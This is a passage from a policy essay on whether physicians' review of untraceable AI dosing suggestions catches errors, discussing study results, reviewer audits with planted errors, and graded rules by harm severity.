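The same experiment shows a danger in relying on citations. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right alone, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Still, the result suggests that physicians treat unsupported answers with suspicion, as the limit is meant to encourage. That suspicion also has a drawback, because physicians adopted only 17 of 50 correct but apparently unsupported answers that would have fixed their own mistakes.

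Other studies suggest that adding a person is not reliably better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported judgements of whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 cases, which corrected 29 errors and created 38. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Two of the randomised trials described in *AI Consilium* did not find that physicians with AI outperformed the AI alone.

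Hospitals should therefore measure their own reviewers. An audit of unreviewed outputs gives *e*, planted errors give *d*, and correct outputs mixed in with them give *f*. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate detection, so hospitals should also count the real errors that reviewers miss. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often it is wrong.

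### Three alternatives

One alternative is to exclude untraceable output altogether. Rudin comes close to this, arguing that black boxes should stay out of high-stakes decisions unless no understandable model can match their accuracy. The draft Annex 22 similarly keeps language models out of critical drug manufacturing. Both would exclude whole kinds of model, whether or not their output is logged. But exclusion has the advantage of not depending on a hurried doctor to notice an error.

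Banning untraceable output would also throw away useful warnings. If an assistant flags a dose as twice the usual amount, a doctor can check the claim in a minute, and the warning may save the patient's hearing. A false warning usually wastes only that minute. Untraceable output is much less dangerous when it prompts an extra check than when it leads someone to skip one.

A second alternative is to admit output after performance testing, as London favours and FDA allows for clinical software it regulates as a device. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rough rule for how much testing would justify skipping review. If *q* is the highest acceptable error rate, the tester needs about 3/*q* audited outputs without an error. With the better reviewer in the example, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.57% of doses are wrong, so the hospital would need about 530 correct doses in a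 row, and more if one was wrong.

That much testing is feasible, but it has to start again when the vendor changes the model, and doses for children would need their own test. The hospital also has to know that the tested version produced the dose shown to the doctor. Performance testing can therefore replace an explanation, but not the part of the provenance record that identifies the system.

The third alternative is to base the requirement on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether an independent check is available. Six trade associations, including the drug makers' federation EFPIA, asked for a broadly similar approach at their February meeting with EMA. Drapeau's view that weaker assurance about a model calls for stronger assurance about the person also supports a graded rule. The hospital might apply such a rule as follows.

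| Use of the assistant | Possible harm | Independent check | What an untraceable output may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that a dose looks too high | Usually a short delay | Guideline and patient's file | Prompt a second look |
| Propose a dose on the morning round | Permanent hearing loss | Guideline and kidney test, with time to use them | Prompt the doctor's own calculation |
| Propose the first dose for sepsis | Death | No time to check the proposal | Nothing; the doctor follows the standard protocol |
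| Switch off an alarm | Death | None at that moment | Nothing |

A graded rule fits the calculation better than a uniform limit, because severity and reversibility affect *L* and an independent check affects *d*, but it is easier to manipulate. A vendor gains by describing the possible harm as mild, and a short-staffed hospital gains by claiming that its doctors have time to check. Someone who benefits from neither claim should set the grades before the assistant is used. If a later test with planted errors shows that doctors on the morning round catch too few to break even, the hospital should stop showing them untraceable doses.
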